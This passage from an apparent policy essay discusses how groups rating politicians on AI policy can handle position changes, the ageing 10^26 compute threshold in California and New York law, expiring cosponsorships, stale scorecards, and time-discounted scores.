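| Replace the old mark | +3 | Vote with the industry, then sponsor a bill before the election |
| Show both with dates | −3 (May 2025), +3 (August 2026) | Change early, while there is time to build a new record |

When a politician changes position, the group can avoid misleading voters by showing both the old rating and the new one. The old rating alone misinforms voters if the change is real, and the new rating alone makes Ellis, who came to oppose the moratorium later, look the same as a colleague who opposed it from the start. However, a hurried reader may want a single rating.

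A group that needs a single score could average the marks by time. Ellis held the old position (−3) for 15 of the 18 months and the new one (+3) for 3, so the average is (15 × −3 + 3 × 3) ÷ 18 = −2. A colleague who cast the same vote but changed position after three months would get +2. This method rewards an early change, but it is a poor guide to how a sincere late convert will vote next, so the group should print the dated marks beside the average.

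A broad scorecard can hide a reversal. Newsweek still listed Hinson as an AI booster after the election. In an unweighted average of five categories, a move from 5 to 1 on data centers would lower the overall score by only 0.8.

### Should late converts get credit?

A group that wants a law passed needs votes from people who used to oppose it. In Texas, 23 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, back a bill to repeal the data-center tax break. A group that never forgave anyone for supporting the tax break would have little to offer the next senator considering the repeal. A permanent bad mark also removes the group's influence over a senator, who then has nothing more to lose.

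David Crowley, the Democrat who beat Tiffany, also changed position late. He opposed any moratorium on data centers until Tiffany's campaign attacked him as "Data Center David". He then supported a moratorium and an end to Wisconsin's tax exemption. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that he is now working out what to propose as governor. A group that still marked him as an opponent would find it harder to influence those proposals.

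The reply is that easy forgiveness makes the rating useless as a deterrent. If a member knows that one bill in an election year will erase a bad mark, the member can vote for the next moratorium and still have a clean scorecard by the time voters see it. The member can take the industry's support in the first year and the group's approval in the second. Members who held the group's position while it was unpopular get no extra credit.

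Both arguments have merit, and the practical answer is to make politicians who change position earn credit for it. The group could keep the old rating visible and announce what a member must do to change the current one, such as cast a recorded vote or, if leaders allow no vote, go a year without a reversal. Abbott's pause would have failed that test. Shapiro can still pass a similar test by getting his standards written into law, since Democrats won full control of Pennsylvania's government in November.

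### What data centers reveal about frontier regulation

A politician's position on data centers is a weak proxy for their position on frontier regulation, because people object to data centers for many reasons unrelated to how AI models behave. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton et al., 2026) cites a March Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans disapproved of data centers and 72% of respondents cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns. In a Michigan poll that Dailey cites, most voters opposed data centers in their region, but a plurality would consider one within 25 miles if regulations were in place. Weigel argues that anger at the AI industry is also feeding the backlash, but these angry voters may be thinking of jobs or billionaires rather than catastrophic risk.

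Large majorities can support AI regulation and oppose data centers even if many people hold only one of these views, or hold both for different reasons. In a May 2025 poll cited by PolitiFact, 73% of voters wanted the states and the federal government to regulate AI. If 70% of the same voters opposed data centers, as few as 43% could hold both views, and 51% would if the two views were unrelated.

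Newsweek's scores suggest that the link between positions on data centers and safety is weak among members of Congress too. The parties' averages differed by 1.67 points on data centers but were close on safety. If each point of difference on data centers came with half a point on safety, the safety averages would differ by about 0.8 points, other things being equal. The two positions could still be correlated within each party, and a rater could check this using members' individual scores.

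Some candidates' statements also address one AI issue but not another. In *Congress needs to ensure that the AI future belongs to our kids*, Hinson (2026) wrote mainly about staying ahead of China. She asked whether export controls on chips go far enough, which reveals little about whether she would require safety tests for American models. In Axios' survey of possible presidential candidates, Representative Ro Khanna backed a pause on data-center construction in three states but did not directly address a halt to AI development.

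Other candidates have taken positions on both data centers and frontier regulation. Hinojosa's data center plans, such as union labor and protection from higher bills, concern the facilities, but she also signed the AI Pact, promising to support mandatory safety reviews of AI models. Barrett cosponsored a bill to test advanced AI systems for risks to nuclear safety and another to keep humans in control of lethal strikes by autonomous weapons. The pact's promise is vague and the testing bill is narrow, but a rater who looked only at data centers would miss both as evidence of the candidates' positions on frontier regulation.

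General opposition to data centers is also becoming too common to distinguish politicians from one another. ABC News cites a count by the project Data Center Watch in which 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. A question about restrictions would give a rater 0.32 bits of information per winner, compared with 0.94 for a question about a ban. Even the question about a ban would mostly reveal views on building data centers rather than on AI safety.

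A rater can separate candidates' views on data centers from their views on AI safety by asking: "If a data center paid all its own power and water costs and the local community wanted it, should the government still require safety tests for the AI models trained there?" Candidates who are concerned only about the data center itself can answer no.

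## The 10^26 threshold and ratings that go out of date

A politician's rating can become misleading even if their position stays the same for years, because the laws, bills and technology behind the rating change. The 10^26 threshold in two state AI laws shows how quickly this can happen.

### A definition that aged in fourteen months

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The strictest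 duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined the same number of operations with a training cost above $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. An amendment replaced that test with California's wording, including the revenue test for large developers. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

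Four weeks before that date, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The totals include reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so they are comparable with the legal definition. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded 10^26.

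Anthropic therefore probably still counts as a frontier developer, since training one model above the threshold is enough. But SB 53, as worded, requires a transparency report only for new *frontier models*, so a Claude model below the threshold needs none, even if it is the most capable model on sale. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving such a model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

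### What happens to a pledge that copies the number

Suppose a candidate promised in 2025 to vote for independent testing of every model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. In 2027 the candidate, now a member of Congress, keeps the promise by voting for a bill with that threshold, but the bill would not require testing of models like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. If the next bill dropped the threshold and covered models by what they can do, the member could vote no and argue that the pledge didn't apply.

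A scorecard item that gives points for supporting the 10^26 threshold can do more harm. A member who tries to replace the threshold because it misses capable models would score lower than one who hasn't followed the subject since 2025. A fixed threshold can also become too broad. If ordinary training runs had grown past 10^26, a pledge meant for a few frontier models would have covered many unremarkable ones.

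### Wording that lasts longer

| How the pledge defines the models | What could make it go out of date | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Better algorithms or larger ordinary training runs | Outsiders can't easily count the operations |
| A dangerous capability | New dangers that the list leaves out | Someone must test a model to know whether it qualifies |
| The developer's revenue or spending | Inflation or cheaper training | Can miss a small company with a dangerous model |
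| A threshold that an agency can revise | An agency that doesn't act | Candidates must accept a rule that nobody has written yet |

A definition based on capability would probably last longest. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already contains suitable language, listing expert-level help with biological weapons and models that evade their developer's control, but the law applies it only to models above the threshold. A testing rule that covered only dangerous models would also be circular, because a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the rule applied.

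Definitions based on size are easier to apply. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no computation threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. But spending limits go out of date too. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years. A revenue test can miss a new company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell. California's revenue test doesn't fix the 10^26 problem either, because it applies only to companies that have already trained a model above that threshold.

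Lawmakers have also considered letting officials revise the definition. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a new state body set the threshold starting in 2027, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of that bill let the attorney general update the definition of a foundation model. The final law only requires the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department stopped accepting public comments for the first round six months before Kaplan's disclosure. In New York, the first report that could recommend changes isn't due until 2028, under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

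Replacing the 10^26 threshold with a more sophisticated measure may not help. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. But Radar Digital lists three Claude models with nearly identical losses that scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A pledge tied to pretraining loss would have treated all three as equally advanced.

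GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who can entrench ineffective policies by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious risks by acting too late. Pledge writers have an easier task because their wording only has to last one term. A pledge could cover "the most capable models of any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on training AI, and of any other company that the responsible agency adds". This would include an efficiently trained Claude model, and the agency could add a small company that has a dangerous model.

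### When a Congress ends

Cosponsorships all go out of date when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. To continue with an unfinished bill, a sponsor then has to reintroduce it under a new number, often with changed text, and colleagues have to sign on again. Signatures on discharge petitions also lapse.

According to Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a two-page framework on AI risks in April 2024 but didn't turn it into a bill until December. That Congress ended on January 3, 2025, so other senators had less than five weeks to cosponsor the bill. A senator's absence from the list of cosponsors is therefore very weak evidence that they opposed it.

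After a Congress ends, a roll call still records a decision, but a cosponsorship records support for a text that is no longer before Congress. A rater should label it "cosponsored in the 2025–2026 Congress" and shouldn't transfer the credit to a new bill with the same title. Once a sponsor reintroduces the bill, the rater can ask former cosponsors whether they will sign again. The rater should print the reasons of those who decline, because some will have lost interest and others will object to a change in the text.

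The column for the new Congress will be nearly empty for the first months of 2027. "No opportunity yet" is the right entry for members who have had no relevant bill to sign.

### New vocabulary and overtaken requests

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The order left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained. Safety groups had long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds human abilities. A candidate who signed a pledge in August to "ban superintelligence" was promising to ban hypothetical future systems, but a reader who knows the new federal term could think the pledge covers all AI, including spam filters.

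The new term can also confuse automated grading. A search for "artificial intelligence" may miss a senator's latest statement, while a model used to detect concern about superintelligence may wrongly flag a press release about crop forecasts. Raters should search for both terms and check what each speaker means. A pledge should define its own terms so a change in official usage can't alter the promise.

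A request can also go out of date when companies voluntarily do what a group wanted the law to require. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks before the law required it, so a candidate who promised in 2025 to "make sure AI companies publish safety plans" was mostly promising something that already happened. The same may happen with outside audits. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A member who had promised to "support independent audits" could now claim to have kept that promise, even though companies can abandon a voluntary commitment. Adding "required by law" to the pledge would make clear that voluntary audits don't fulfill it.

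New laws raise the standard too. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A month later, Newsom's administration recommended mandatory standards, independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A legislator who supported SB 53 in 2025 may or may not support any of these measures, so the entry should read "supported SB 53 (2025)", not "supports strong AI rules".

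### The fate of the 2024 scorecard

The Center for AI Policy's traffic-light scorecard of campaign websites was still online in July 2026 but had not been updated since September 7, 2024. In 2025 Green-Lowe appealed for donations and warned that the center would have to shut down unless it raised more money within 30 days.

The old page could easily mislead a later reader. Its color rating for Sherrod Brown of Ohio is based on his 2024 campaign website, but a voter who looked him up when he ran again in 2026 could have taken it for a judgment on his new campaign. The page also lists the office each candidate sought but not who won, so Kari Lake, who lost in Arizona, appears with the word "Senator" beside her name.

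The center did revise its model bill, first published in April 2024. The April 2025 version relied more on private auditors and was meant to appeal to Republicans. By then, the scorecard couldn't have shown whether a candidate agreed with the center's current proposals, even if every color had still been accurate.

Pledges can go unmonitored in the same way. Green-Lowe wrote that both candidates the center endorsed had pledged to promote AI safety if elected. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments. He also voted in committee for the moratorium on state laws. If the group that collected his pledge closes, nobody has the job of weighing the letter against the vote.

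### What weekly updates cost

The computing for Amram's planned weekly updates to the AI Risk Record should be cheap, judging by Zephaniah Roe's $300 run, but checking the results takes more effort. If 5% of the 535 members say something relevant in a typical week, and a person needs ten minutes to check each grade, the work takes about four and a half hours a week, or roughly 470 hours over a two-year Congress. That is about twelve weeks of full-time work. Readers most want reliable grades after an AI incident, but if one prompts half of Congress to comment at once, checking that week's grades takes about 45 hours.

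A small group may do better to promise monthly updates and keep to them. Each member's entry should show the date of the last check and the date of the newest evidence, because a site updated yesterday can still base a grade on a quotation from 2023.

### Editions and expiry dates

A rater can avoid many of these problems by publishing dated editions. Each edition has a cut-off date for evidence, a fixed rubric and its own permanent address. When a new edition comes out, the old one stays online with a link to its replacement. A group that updates weekly can save a numbered copy every month, so journalists who quote a grade can cite the version it came from. The group should also store copies with an independent archive, which protects the record if the group closes or quietly changes a page.

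An expiry date on the rating takes little work to add and helps keep readers from mistaking an old rating for a current one. A line of code can display "This scorecard covered the 2026 election and is out of date" on every page from the day after the vote, even if the group no longer has any staff. The group can also release its data and method so that others can continue the work.

Pledges should expire too, usually at the end of the term the candidate is seeking. Otherwise a group may keep listing politicians as supporters of a proposal that has changed since they signed. But a member could put off acting until the pledge expires, so the group should publish its verdict on whether the member kept it a month or two beforehand. A pledge about AI may not make sense for a senator's full six-year term, so a group could ask senators to renew it every two years and publish who declined.

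### Giving old evidence less weight

A rater who wants one current score can reduce the weight of old evidence. If evidence loses half its weight every *h* years, an item that is *t* years old has this weight:

weight = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

Suppose a group rates two members, Hale and Iverson, at the end of 2028 on four votes that are three, two, one and zero years old. Hale opposed the group on the two oldest votes and supported it on the two newest. Iverson did the reverse. If each vote loses half its weight every year, the weights are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.875. Hale's score is (0.5 + 1) ÷ 1.875 = 80%, and Iverson's is 20%.

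| Time for evidence to lose half its weight | Hale | Iverson |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of weight | 50% | 50% |
| 4 years | 59% | 41% |
| 2 years | 67% | 33% |
| 1 year | 80% | 20% |

The weighted scores separate two members who have the same plain average, and they probably predict the next vote better. But the size of the gap depends on the period the rater chose. A group could pick a short period to help a recent convert or a long one to hurt an old opponent, so it should announce the period in advance and publish the results for one or two other periods.

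Discounting affects a sum differently from a weighted average. If a committee vote to keep the state-law moratorium lowered a member's score by 3 points in May 2025, the penalty would shrink to 0.375 points by May 2028, and one new cosponsorship worth 1 point would more than cancel it. In a weighted average, all the weights halve together, so Hale could stay at 80% indefinitely without taking another position on AI.

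The greater danger is that a member's past record would barely count. A vote in the first year of a senator's term would have only 1/32 of its original weight five years later, as the next election approached. Senators could oppose the group early in their terms, then raise their scores with a few easy signatures before the election.

One remedy is to discount statements and cosponsorships but keep roll calls at full weight. This preserves the evidence that members most want voters to forget, but a member who has sincerely changed her mind will take longer to raise her score. Whichever rule it uses, the group should print the complete record beside the score, with dates and no discounts. A voter could then see that Hale scores 80% and also that she opposed the group in 2025 and 2026.
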